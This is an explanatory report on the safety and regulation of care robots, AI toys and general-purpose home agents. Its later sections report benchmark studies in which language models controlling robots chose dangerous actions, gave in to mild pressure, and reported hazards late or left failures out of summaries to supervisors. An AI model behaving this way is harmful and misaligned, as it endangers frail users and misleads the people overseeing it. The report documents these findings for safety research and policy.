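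This is a rough but quite sensible way to calibrate trust. But these children belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology, they worked in small teams that each included an adult, and all were older than the three-year-olds some makers sell to. Better speech recognition could also raise children's trust without making the answers safer, because a fluent toy would give them fewer reasons to test it.

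*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) reports a workshop in which young children designed an AI character, tried it out, and changed it when it didn't behave as they wanted. The children used software with no physical toy. The researchers had records of what the children did but not of what they thought about it. The two studies suggest that children can examine a toy critically when an adult makes a game of it. Neither followed the children long enough to show what happens after months of playing with such a toy alone.

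### What a parent can see

A parent in the kitchen may hear the toy's cheerful voice from the bedroom without catching the words. Testing the toy before handing it over can miss dangerous answers, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If a toy gives a dangerous answer to a question one time in 20, a parent who asks that question five times has a 77% chance of hearing only safe answers.

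Parents can also be misled by listening only to the start of a conversation. In PIRG's 2026 tests, the filters on the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, so a parent who leaves after the first five minutes hears the toy at its best. Care homes don't have this problem when they spot-check bed sensors, because a sensor is no more likely to miss a fall at the end of the night than at the beginning.

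Parental controls fill only part of the gap. Murray and colleagues found that some toys had few or none. Controls can also fail to work as labeled. Miko 3 gave directions to the matches even with the child's age set to five, and Ropet's Minor Mode didn't stop it from taking photos. The most dependable control in these tests may be the one that turns off Miko 3's chatbot, because it leaves only the robot's games, videos and lessons. The tool argument is a defense of machines like this, which have a limited list of functions.

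A written transcript would let parents check what they had missed. If a child and a toy talked for half an hour a day and together produced 100 words a minute, the transcript would run to 3,000 words. That is about 12 minutes' reading every evening, and few parents would keep it up for long. Software could pick out the worrying passages, but it might miss the same things as the toy's own filter. Bondu's console showed that keeping transcripts is also risky, because a record detailed enough for a parent to supervise with could harm the child if a stranger read it.

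A toy's design affects whether the family knows when it is recording. One toy that Murray and colleagues tested records only while someone holds down a button. Another starts when it hears a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the speaker stops. A third listens all the time, and surprised the researchers by joining in a nearby conversation. The button is less convenient for the child, but it is the only one of the three designs that a parent can understand at a glance.

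According to the published accounts, consumer groups, security researchers or journalists found the faults in Cayla, Kumma, Bondu and the Contixo cat. None of the accounts mentions a parent. Parents may well have noticed problems and complained only to the maker. But outside investigators have clear advantages over parents, since they can ask a toy hundreds of unpleasant questions, compare it with other toys and inspect a login page.

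They can't test everything, though. The coalition that wrote to Amazon counted more than 50 AI toys on the retailer's American site, and PIRG tested seven. A company can also change the model behind a toy at any time, so a toy that did well in a November test may behave differently by March.

### Evidence of benefit

Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language. They also mention early research on tailoring lessons to each student, which has worked in college classes. Vollmer and colleagues cite several studies in which social robots encouraged healthy social behaviour in autistic children. They suggest that children's readiness to conform to a robot could be useful in health care or education, provided the robot is right.

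These results come mostly from systems built for a specific purpose, often with a teacher or therapist nearby, so they are weak evidence for a general-purpose chatbot in a teddy bear. The Moxie parents' offers to pay more suggest that some families found the robot valuable, and they knew their children better than any reviewer did. But some may have offered the money to spare a child the loss of the robot, not because they thought it had taught the child anything.

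Makers mostly answer criticism by pointing to their safeguards. Miko told Newsweek that its robot does better than leading general-purpose models on child safety and is certified as complying with American children's privacy rules. The safety claim comes from Miko's internal tests, so outsiders can't check it, although PIRG's finding that the robot improved lends it some support. A safe toy may still not benefit children, and only studies of children could show whether it does.

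The critics' broadest claim has the same weakness. Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay told NPR that AI toys create "false trust and friendship" and replace time with people (Michigan Public, 2025). This is plausible, and it resembles what happened to the ElliQ owner who skipped bingo, but a toy might just as easily replace television. Murray and colleagues say it is too early for long-term data on how chatbots affect children.

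### What would settle the balance of benefit and harm

The first thing to measure is how often a toy says something unsafe in ordinary play. With parents' consent, researchers outside the company could read a random sample of conversations, including long ones. If they read 3,000 and found nothing unsafe, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000. At that rate, a toy that 50,000 children use once a day could still produce up to 50 unsafe conversations daily. The researchers would have to repeat the review whenever the maker changed the model.

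Injuries will be harder to trace. American emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries a year among children aged 14 and under, according to Murray and colleagues. If a child burned himself with matches that an AI toy had helped him find, the hospital would probably record a burn, not a toy-related injury. To link the injury to the toy, staff would need to ask where the child got the idea.

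Researchers could test whether the toys help or harm development by recruiting several hundred families who already want one. A third would get the toy, a third would get the same toy with the chatbot turned off, and the rest would wait a year. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the chatbot adds anything, just as the Australian trial of PARO compared the robot with a plush seal. Researchers should measure the children's language, how long they spend playing with other children, and whether they check the toy's answers with an adult. California and New York have passed temporary bans on sales, which will make such a trial harder to run there.

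Some of the children should be three or four years old, because makers sell to that age group and Dangol and colleagues observed only children six or older. The trial should also record what happens when a family puts the toy away or its maker closes. Embodied gave its customers only weeks to prepare their children. Researchers could plan the ending in advance and learn which children take it badly and how much a parent's explanation helps.

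## How regulators have responded

Regulators mostly deal with care robots through laws written for something else. A lifting robot falls under machine safety law, PARO under American medical-device law, a talking bear under toy law, and ElliQ probably under a New York law about AI companions. Requirements are therefore uneven, and a companion robot may have to meet detailed ones for its battery but none for its advice about medicine. Care homes have separate duties to prevent and report accidents, whatever equipment they use.

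### Rules on the machine

The main international standard is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014 for "personal care robots". Makers follow it voluntarily unless a law or a buyer requires it. The draft replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers fixed, mobile and wearable robots and sets requirements for manufacturers and suppliers. It adds clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and robots that use lifts, and removes those on robots that carry people. ISO registered a final draft for approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026.

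The new edition won't apply to toys or medical devices. It deals mainly with physical safety but has short clauses on mental stress and a robot's autonomous decisions. The draft also uses figures from factory safety standards, such as how fast people reach towards a machine, and tells designers to consider whether these suit elderly people and children.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the safety-software company IBF Solutions. Under the regulation, a machine that changes its own behaviour as it learns must stay within its "defined task and movement space". Its maker must also ensure that it records its safety-related decisions and logs any safety software installed after the sale.

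The regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a function that keeps a supervisor informed remotely and lets that person stop the machine. The machine must not run when this function is off. This could matter a great deal for wheeled robots in homes, but "where relevant" gives makers some latitude, and the regulation doesn't say who in a household would be the supervisor. It also doesn't cover most monitoring robots, since a bed sensor, for example, has no moving parts and so isn't legally a machine.

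Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has treated PARO as a Class II device, the middle of its three risk classes, since 2009. A similar robotic seal sold as a pet, with no claim to treat anything, would generally fall outside these rules. Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. American nursing homes must report such deaths to both the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker. In Mitsubishi's Japanese survey, by contrast, few facilities said they passed near misses on to manufacturers.

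In 2025 the EU adopted a new toy safety regulation that requires manufacturers to consider the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, but it applies only from 1 August 2030. Until then, toys have to meet a directive from 2009, long before toys could hold open-ended conversations. Authorities have sometimes used other laws instead. Germany banned the Cayla doll as a concealed transmitter, and the FTC acted against Apitor over children's location data.

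### A hazard analysis for lifting a person

Machine safety rules are based on hazard analysis. A company designing a lifting robot like Hug, which staff at Sakura tried, would work out how the robot could hurt someone and what to do about it.

The company first sets limits on how the robot will be used. It might decide that the robot will move a person of up to 100 kg from a bed to a wheelchair, on a level floor, with a trained carer beside it. It also has to consider misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as a carer in a hurry using the robot to lift someone who isn't sitting properly.

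The engineers then list what could go wrong and estimate each risk from how bad the injury would be and how likely it is. They try to remove the hazard by changing the design. If some risk remains they add a safeguard, and they rely on instructions only for what is left. ISO's draft goes through these steps in the same order for each hazard, and then requires the maker to check that the measures work. For the lifting robot, part of the analysis might look like this:

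| What could go wrong | Change to the design | Safeguard | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery dies during a lift | An arm that holds its position without power | A hand-operated way to lower the person | Charge after every shift |
| The person slides off | A deeper chest support | A sensor that blocks the lift until the person's weight is in the right place | Check the person's posture first |
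| The machine tips at a doorway | A wider base | A tilt sensor that stops the wheels | Use only on level floors |

Safeguards that depend on electronics can fail, so the engineers also decide how reliable each must be. ISO's draft follows the approach of an existing standard, ISO 13849, which has five levels of reliability. The highest allows fewer than one dangerous failure of the safeguard in 10 million hours of use, and the next allows fewer than one in a million hours. A safeguard needs the highest level if the injury could be serious, the person is often exposed to the danger, and nobody has much chance of avoiding the harm. If a carer could stop the arm in time, the second-highest level may be enough.

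Suppose 10,000 of these robots each run for two hours a day, for a total of 7.3 million hours a year. Across all of them, the safeguard would fail dangerously less than once a year at the highest level and could fail up to seven times a year at the second-highest. A failure hurts someone only if the hazard the safeguard protects against arises before anyone notices the failure. The required reliability is therefore already based on having a supervisor. If the company later sells the robot to couples who live alone, it will have to redo the calculation.

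The analysis also assumes that the company knows what the robot will do. ISO's draft ties a robot's hazards to the job it does, how complicated it is to install and how closely people interact with it. If an update lets the same robot lift people off the floor after a fall, the engineers have to redo the analysis, because the person may have a broken hip and there is no mattress underneath. They can do this for ten new functions, but they can't list everything a talking robot might say, so they have to test a sample of conversations and accept that some bad answers will get through.

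Even for a machine with one function, a list of hazards can be incomplete. It may omit a care home's change to lower beds, or the chance that a walking frame's automatic brakes will startle its user. Makers need incident reports to find such hazards.

### Rules on behaviour in Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, imposes its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems must keep logs and allow human oversight, and their makers must monitor them after sale. Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

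| Duty | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recognising emotions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Matching requirements for AI in machines | None | By 2 August 2028 |

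For now, the main duty in the table that applies to a companion robot is to disclose that it is an AI. Disclosure is useful, but it does the least for the people who most need protection. Some children still see a robot as alive after seeing its machinery, and a person with dementia may forget the disclosure within minutes.

Whether a companion robot will later count as high-risk depends on its design. One that infers its owner's mood from her face or voice probably would, because it recognises emotions. AI in a regulated product can also count if it is a "safety component" and the product needs an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments say that AI meant to prevent or reduce health risks performs a safety function, while AI meant only for convenience or for assisting users doesn't. Because the maker states the purpose, companies have a reason to say that a device isn't for emergencies. ElliQ's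 maker already says this, which is honest for a device that can't detect falls, but owners may still rely on it in an emergency. However, the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure would endanger people.

*EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, says that a product doesn't need an outside assessor merely because it contains high-risk AI. The maker can still assess its own product against agreed standards if product law allows it.

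EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery manufacturers won't, in principle, need a second assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, reflecting the AI Act's articles on human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Those articles don't include the one that requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign its oversight to competent people. A care home may therefore buy a robot designed for supervision without having any duty under machinery law to assign someone to supervise it.

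The amendments also weakened a duty on training. Organisations that use AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. A care home could satisfy this duty with one training session and still have night staff who don't know how to start the monitoring system, which is what led to the broken bone described in the Mitsubishi interviews.

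### California, New York and China

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must say a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a published procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

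The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts simple voice assistants in speakers, but putting a chatbot in a robot doesn't exempt it. The law would apply to some of what testers found in AI toys, notably the sexual conversations. It has no rule about knives or matches, so it wouldn't have stopped Kumma, the teddy bear, from explaining how to light a match. California and New York have since gone further by passing temporary bans on the sale of AI toys.

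New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It defines a companion as a system that simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ starts conversations, asks its owner how she is and adapts to her over time, so the law appears to cover it. ElliQ doesn't fit the exemptions, which cover uses such as customer service and office software.

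If the law applies to ElliQ, its maker has to remind owners at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. The company also needs a way to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the owner to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. But the law doesn't require anyone to read ElliQ's updates about an owner's pain or mood, and the state's case managers aren't expected to check them consistently.

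In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require much more direct supervision. If a user says he intends to kill himself, a person at the company would have to take over the conversation and notify his guardian or emergency contact. Companies would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and alert that contact if the user's life, health or property seemed to be in danger. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use an AI for emotional companionship, and guardians could receive warnings, see summaries of use and set time limits.

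The draft would also forbid services that imitate an older user's relatives. Such imitation can be dangerous because someone with dementia might do whatever a machine with her son's voice asked. But the ban could also cover harmless or helpful uses. If an AI generated the recording of a daughter's voice that persuaded her father to go back to bed, it might be unlawful. A doll like Hyodol, which has a grandchild-like character, would be a borderline case.

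A company that follows these rules needs staff who can take over at any hour, so the draft would turn remote supervision from an optional service into a required expense of selling the product. The company would also have to read or automatically analyse very private conversations, and false alarms would be common. A legal duty to respond doesn't make software better at detecting emergencies, and CareCall's developers refused to promise that their system would detect them.

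### Rules on the care provider

In November 2025, Japan's health ministry (MHLW) issued guidelines on preventing and handling accidents in care facilities. They replace guidance from the 2012 financial year that covered only one type of nursing home. The guidelines mostly explain duties that already exist in ministerial orders. A facility must have written rules on accidents, a committee, regular training and a named person in charge of safety. Since 2021, facilities that lack any of these have received lower fees for every resident until they fix the problem.

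The guidelines tell facilities to treat care technology as a tool and avoid relying on it entirely. Staff should set a monitoring robot's alerts for each resident, because using the same settings for everyone can make alarms ring almost constantly. The guidelines describe one home that used sleep data to wake residents at different times, so staff weren't helping everybody up at once, and morning falls decreased. Another installed ceiling lifts wherever residents needed transferring and stopped having skin tears and bruises from transfers.

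The guidelines also describe deciding to "observe more often" as a poor remedy after a resident falls out of bed, because staff are already short of time and the cause remains. They recommend extra checks for a specific reason and a limited period. In one example, a resident fell after a change of medication, and the facility decided to increase its nightly rounds from four to six for three days after any such change. Homes could similarly add checks for a few days after a monitoring robot gets new software.

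Facilities must tell the family promptly about any accident. They must also report every death and every injury that needs medical treatment to the municipality within five days, though they can send their analysis of the cause later. The guidelines contain no instruction to report to the robot's maker.

Care homes that want to follow the guidelines may not have time to. The Japan Research Institute, which prepared the guidelines for the ministry, reviewed earlier surveys in a study for MHLW. In one survey, 37% of nursing homes of the main type said they were too busy to work out measures against accidents as an organisation, and 62% had trouble finding time for training. The institute also interviewed 12 care providers chosen as likely examples of good practice. Their methods are worth copying, but they can't show how an overstretched home would use a 60-page document.

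Elsewhere, inspectors also judge the care home rather than the robot. American nursing homes that take federal money must give each resident "adequate supervision" to prevent accidents, and inspectors visit unannounced at least every 15 months. In England, care homes must notify the Care Quality Commission of serious injuries. The home's duty is to the resident, so it stays the same after every software update, even though an inspector may never ask which version a bed sensor runs. If a new version misses falls, the home must still find the residents who have fallen.

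A monitoring robot could raise the legal standard a facility must meet. According to the Japanese guidelines, a facility's liability for an accident depends on whether it could have foreseen and avoided it. If a sensor has recorded a resident getting up at 2 a.m. every night for a week, the facility will find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a fall the next night.

### Whether product rules can handle change after sale

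Supporters of existing product law have a good case when a machine's tasks are fixed. Engineers know how to analyse a lift, and machine safety authorities understand motors and brakes better than a new AI regulator would. If the AI Act also applied directly, makers would have to prove the same thing twice. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's guide, presents moving machines out of the Act's direct regime as a way to end this duplication.

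Product law has also begun to deal with updates. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change after sale can require a new assessment if the maker didn't plan it and it creates a new hazard. The FDA lets makers of AI medical devices describe future changes and how they will test each one. A new EU directive on liability covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a company can be liable for a defect that its update introduces. That liability gives companies a financial reason to test their updates even if no regulator checks them.

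Those who want new duties argue that these mechanisms work only for changes that somebody can describe beforehand. The maker of a companion robot can plan to replace the robot's language model every year, but in 2027 it can't assess a model that another company will release in 2029. The robot's motors and casing stay the same, so it still looks like the product that passed its tests. Liability also works badly for harm caused by a robot's advice. A woman who lives alone and skips her pills on a robot's advice may not remember what it said, and her family would have to prove it.

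Under the EU's transition rules, set by the European Parliament and Council, a maker can go on selling a high-risk model without meeting the new duties if it lawfully sold at least one identical unit before they started. It loses this exemption if it significantly changes the design. Suppose a toy goes on sale in June 2028 and gets a new language model in 2030. Treating the update as a significant change would give the maker a reason to keep the old and possibly less safe language model, but not treating it as one would leave a toy with entirely different behaviour exempt.

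Responsibility is also split between companies. According to Cooley, the EU's AI Office supervises an AI system when the same company or group makes both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. Toy companies usually build on another company's model, so national authorities will generally supervise the toy while the AI Office oversees the model's developer. The behaviour of FoloToy's bear improved within weeks after OpenAI suspended the company, which suggests that the model's supplier may have more power over a toy than either regulator does.

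Product rules seem adequate for a lifting robot that does the same thing every day, provided that its maker hears about accidents. They aren't adequate for robots that talk, because a remote update can change the software, which is the part most likely to cause harm. The most useful new duty would be to repeat the safety tests before each significant software change and publish the results. This needn't be expensive. If an update causes a toy to say something unsafe in one conversation out of 200, a test of 600 conversations has a 95% chance of catching it, and a computer can run most of them.

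### Who must supervise and who must report

| Rule | Who must supervise | Who must report harm |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Nobody by name, though some mobile robots must have a function for a remote supervisor | The maker, if it finds that a product is dangerous; reports of serious AI incidents by August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk toys and medical devices from August 2028 | Organisations that use the product, but not families | The maker, to national authorities |
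| US medical-device law | Nobody, though nursing homes have a separate duty to supervise residents | The maker, to the FDA; nursing homes, to the maker and in some cases the FDA |
| California's and New York's chatbot laws | Nobody | In California, operators must report yearly from July 2027 how often they refer users to crisis services; in New York, nobody |
| China's draft of December 2025 | The company, when a user is in danger | The company, to a guardian or emergency contact |
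| Japan's rules for care facilities | The facility | The facility, to the municipality and the family |

The biggest gap is in private homes. A daughter who gives her mother a companion robot has no legal duty to watch its alerts, and it would be unreasonable to impose one. Except under China's draft, the company generally has no duty to watch them either. General consumer law in the EU and the United States requires makers to tell the authorities when they learn that a product has seriously injured someone or has a dangerous defect. But a maker learns about a missed reminder or bad advice only if someone notices it and complains, and the owner may be the least able to do either.

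Public agencies could close part of this gap without a new law. When New York gives out an ElliQ or a Korean district gives out a Hyodol, the contract could name who reads the alerts and at what hours, and require the maker to report harm to the agency. Families who buy a device themselves wouldn't be covered, but they could see from the contract what a careful buyer asks for.

### Measuring whether a rule works

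The number of companies that comply with a rule is a poor measure of safety. The number of reported accidents can also mislead, because a good reporting rule will make it rise at first. Regulators should therefore also track injuries that are hard to overlook, such as broken hips in hospital records. If a rule halved the accident rate in Mitsubishi's survey, the drop would be unmistakable across 1,000 facilities. Across 100 facilities, accidents would fall from 12 a year to six, which could easily be chance.

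Japan may soon be able to detect faults in care robots by pooling accident reports. In late 2023 a government advisory council called for a national database of care accidents that the ministry, prefectures and municipalities could all use, and the ministry has since introduced a standard form for electronic reports. If the form asked whether a robot was in use and which model, officials could spot a faulty sensor after a few reports from different towns. The database would be more useful if makers received the reports about their own products. One measure of success would be the time between the first report of a fault and a warning to every facility with that model.

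To test rules on behaviour, regulators could buy companion robots and AI toys anonymously, ask them the same questions every few months, and repeat the questions soon after each update. If California's law works, sexual content should become rarer in toys sold there, including late in long conversations, where PIRG found that some filters weakened. To test disclosure rules, researchers could ask owners after a month what they think the robot would do if they fell and couldn't speak. If many ElliQ owners say it would call an ambulance, the reminders that they are talking to a machine don't tell them what matters most for their safety.

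## What changes when the helper is a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose agent attempts whatever its owner asks with the tools it has, which may be a robot body, accounts with a pharmacy, a bank and a doctor's office, or both. It would help the same people who now live with care robots, so much of the evidence still applies. An owner with dementia may not notice a mistake, a daughter in another state hears about it late, and anyone who gets too many false alarms stops responding.

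### What no longer holds

The biggest loss with a general-purpose agent is the short list of functions a supervisor could check. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested language models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot with just 11 skills, such as going to a place or picking something up. A four-step job can combine those skills in 14,641 ways, not counting the choice of object or patient. Checking every combination wouldn't help much, because a job can be harmful even if each step is harmless. One test command tells the robot to give a patient medicine labelled for somebody else. Picking up the box and handing it over are harmful only because of the name on the label.

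The surroundings matter for the same reason. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a review of models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, attributes household risk more to untidy homes and vulnerable people than to the type of task. Bringing someone a glass of water is safe in most homes, but not if that person can't swallow thin liquids.

*Redefining Elderly Care with Agentic AI* (Khalil, Ahmad and Ali, 2025) proposes that agents book appointments, run smart-home controls, use online services and alert carers, with a person kept in the loop. This would be a real help to someone who can't manage a pharmacy's website. But an agent with access to a person's accounts can also do lasting damage without moving anything, a kind of harm that neither a lifting robot nor a bed sensor can cause. If it cancels the wrong repeat prescription, the tablets won't run out until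 weeks later, and by then nobody may connect the two events.

An intruder could use the same access. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) point out that criminals already take over laptops for their data and sensors, and that someone in control of a home robot could use it to spy on, intimidate or injure the people who live there. The intruder may be an abusive partner who knows the password. Every supervisor who can watch or steer the robot remotely also needs a login, which gives intruders another way in.

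### What is in homes in late 2026

Few caregiving robots in homes are general-purpose agents yet. The Marquises' Stretch 4 in New Hampshire could in principle do many jobs with its arm, but the university laboratory that runs it uses it for only a few. According to ABC News, the robot asks Brian Marquis whether he wants to exercise and tells him to answer yes or no, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

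NEO, a $20,000 humanoid from 1X, is meant to do far more. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reports that a factory in Hayward, California, is in full production and that 1X plans the first deliveries to homes by the end of 2026. The company says NEO will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights by itself. The Robot Report explains that if NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely while it learns.

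It is unclear how much of the work these operators will do. 1X has not said which functions will run without help at launch, according to OODA Loop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. In October 2026 the Russian magazine Computerra still described NEO as a robot that works under an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot* summarises an earlier Wall Street Journal test in which the reporter saw no autonomous actions, though the robot may have improved since.

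Teleoperation makes it harder for owners to learn how far to trust the robot. If NEO loads the dishwasher perfectly, the owner can't tell from the result whether the software or an employee in a headset was controlling it. She may then trust it with her best glasses when the software is working alone. If the robot clearly showed when a person was controlling it, she could judge the software and the operator separately.

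Robots that lift people are further from use in the home. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory test of AIREC, a Japanese humanoid on a wheeled base. It lifted a medical mannequin from a hospital bed, turned, and set it down in a wheelchair without human help, which no humanoid had done before. Older Japanese robots had lifted real people, but a carer had to help, for example by raising the person's legs.

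The mannequin was 155 cm tall and weighed only 15 kg. According to the Chinese technology outlet APPSO, the team also loosely fastened its wrists and knees to make it easier to handle. In simulation, AIREC's software had learned to adjust the robot's grip when random forces pushed the body it was holding. On the real robot, however, the team replayed recorded movements, so the robot couldn't react if the mannequin slipped. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed.

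Miller and colleagues calculate that holding a 50 kg person half a metre away would take about 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC's motors are rated at 220. They expect stronger motors to solve that. They consider safety the more fundamental barrier, because no one can guarantee that the software won't make a dangerous movement when the situation changes slightly. They also want touch sensors over the robot's whole body before it holds a person. AIREC has a general-purpose body, but its software has so far learned only one job. According to APPSO, the Japanese programme behind AIREC aims to have a robot changing nappies by 2030.

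Talking assistants are much closer to everyday use. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, only just begun, that is putting Amazon speakers into the apartments of older people in an assisted-living community. The speakers run Robin, an assistant that uses a language model and has information about each resident's hobbies and the community's activities. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident has picked.

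In an earlier experiment by the same group, seven people with mild cognitive impairment, each with a care partner, used a speaker that gave medication reminders over 20 weeks. It followed fixed scripts and had no language model. About 38% of users' interactions with it came from misunderstandings. One typical reply was "Are you sure I have not taken it", and the speaker couldn't explain what the reminder was based on. The researchers had planned to count conversation as a sign of success, but found that much of it consisted of people trying to correct the device. A language model could give a fluent explanation, but unless it has data on whether the pill has left the box, the explanation will be a guess.

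### Dangerous commands and dangerous scenes

Studies of care robots that use such models rarely report how often the robots fail. Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026), in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, found that most of these robots can talk but have little ability to act physically. Adding a language model often makes them more pleasant to use. In a hospital day unit for older patients, one robot's usability score rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 after the team added a model and made other improvements. But few studies report near misses or how often a person had to step in. One study that did publish its logs found that the software's confidence was too low to handle 47% of the requests it identified, so it gave a stock reply. Qiu and colleagues rightly praise this openness, because a robot is easier to supervise when its failure rate is known, even if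 that rate is high.

In December 2023, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots whether various tasks were acceptable for a robot. All four approved of taking away people's mobility aids without permission. Each chatbot accepted between one and ten harmful tasks. They were more likely to accept a harmful task when the prompt described the actions, such as collecting credit cards, than when it named the crime.

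The counts are out of date because those chatbots are three years old, and the researchers asked each question only once. The mobility aid is still a good example because harm can happen without anyone intending it. If an owner asks a robot to tidy the bedroom and it puts her walking frame in the corner, she may fall on her way to the toilet that night.

Nakao and Takemoto ran a much larger test, with 270 harmful commands and 72 models released up to April 2026. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the commands, though individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Commands that sounded plausible, such as changing a device's settings or ignoring an alarm, led to violations more often than commands to break things. Extra medical training made no consistent difference. For the 17 worst models, adding reminders to behave responsibly reduced the average violation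 rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%.

A frail owner is more likely to give an innocent command in a dangerous situation than a malicious one. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on 11 such tasks, set in a laboratory or a family kitchen. In one, someone asks the robot to clear away a knife, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt gave each model the same information in several forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. If a model refused, a scripted operator urged it up to three times to continue.

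Across all tasks, models chose the dangerous action 14% of the time in chat and 47% when they controlled the simulated arm. They put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 cases when they gave a single answer, and in 69 of 120 when they worked step by step. The whole increase came from three models with downloadable weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every form of the test, and two GPT-6 models never went above 10%.

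All of these scenes contained a hazard, and in the versions behind these figures the only safe response was to refuse, so the rate on an ordinary day should be far from 47%. The arm, the liquids and the curtains were also simulated. But the comparison between forms is sound, and it matters to anyone choosing a home robot, because a maker that reports how safely its model answers questions may not have tested how safely it controls a robot.

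### What an agent tells its supervisor

When a bed sensor goes silent, the carer wonders whether something is wrong. A general-purpose agent that has failed may still send a clear, friendly account of what it did, and a remote supervisor has to decide whether to believe it.

In Alt's step-by-step tests, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 55% of the unsafe cases and never mentioned it in 32%. The 55% includes flags in the models' private reasoning as well as in what they told the operator, so a real supervisor would probably have been warned less often.

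Some of the reports were truthful but came too late to be useful. DeepSeek's model noted in its reasoning that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, and that it would pour the bleach and then mention the gas in its final report. It did both. A supervisor who reads reports in the evening would have learned about the gas several hours after the pour.

A report could also leave out what went wrong. If the pharmacy's website times out and the agent writes only that it has dealt with the week's errands, the daughter will assume that the tablets are on their way.

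A supervisor can protect herself by checking evidence that the agent didn't produce. The pharmacy's confirmation email shows whether an order went through, and a photograph of the pill box shows what is in it. Checking these takes longer than reading the agent's summary, so people will presumably be tempted to rely on the summary.

### One request, four supervisors

Suppose a woman of 84 who lives alone tells her agent, "Sort out my medicines." The agent controls a robot with an arm and a camera and can use her pharmacy account. Last month her doctor replaced one blood thinner with another. Both boxes are in the cupboard, and the pharmacy still has the old drug on repeat order. If she takes both, she could bleed dangerously. The agent should fill her weekly pill box without the old drug, have the repeat order stopped, and set the old box aside.

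Four kinds of supervisor could catch a mistake. The costs below are illustrative and exclude the robot and its software. They assume that the relative spends two minutes on each of five approval requests a day, the operator works one hour a day at $30 an hour, and the supervising software makes two referrals a week to a pharmacist, who spends five minutes on each at $60 an hour.

| Who supervises | Yearly cost | Privacy price | Weakest point |
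|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Only her own time | Nobody else need see anything | Her memory and judgement |
| A relative | About 60 unpaid hours | Family members see her health, post and spending | Slow or careless approval |
| A paid remote operator | About $11,000 | A stranger sees inside her home | Knows neither her nor her medicines |
| Software that refers doubtful cases | About $520 | Software reads everything; a pharmacist sees a few cases | Mistakes that raise no doubt |

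The agent notices the two blood thinners and asks whether both belong in the pill box. The user says that she has always taken the white ones and that the doctor knows about it. The agent's next step depends on how easily she can persuade it. In Alt's tests, when models abandoned a refusal, about three-quarters of the time it was after the first and mildest reassurance, which contained no new information. Claude Fable 5.2 obeyed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 step-by-step cases but gave in to the operator in 54 more, while the GPT-6 models never gave in.

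Alt suggests that an override should count only if it names the specific danger and comes from someone entitled to give it. The woman would have to say she knows both drugs thin the blood and still wants both, which she is unlikely to say if the change has confused her. If her mind is clear, she may be the best supervisor of the four, because she knows her own history and has a right to take some risks with her own body. Alt's scenes didn't include risks of that kind.

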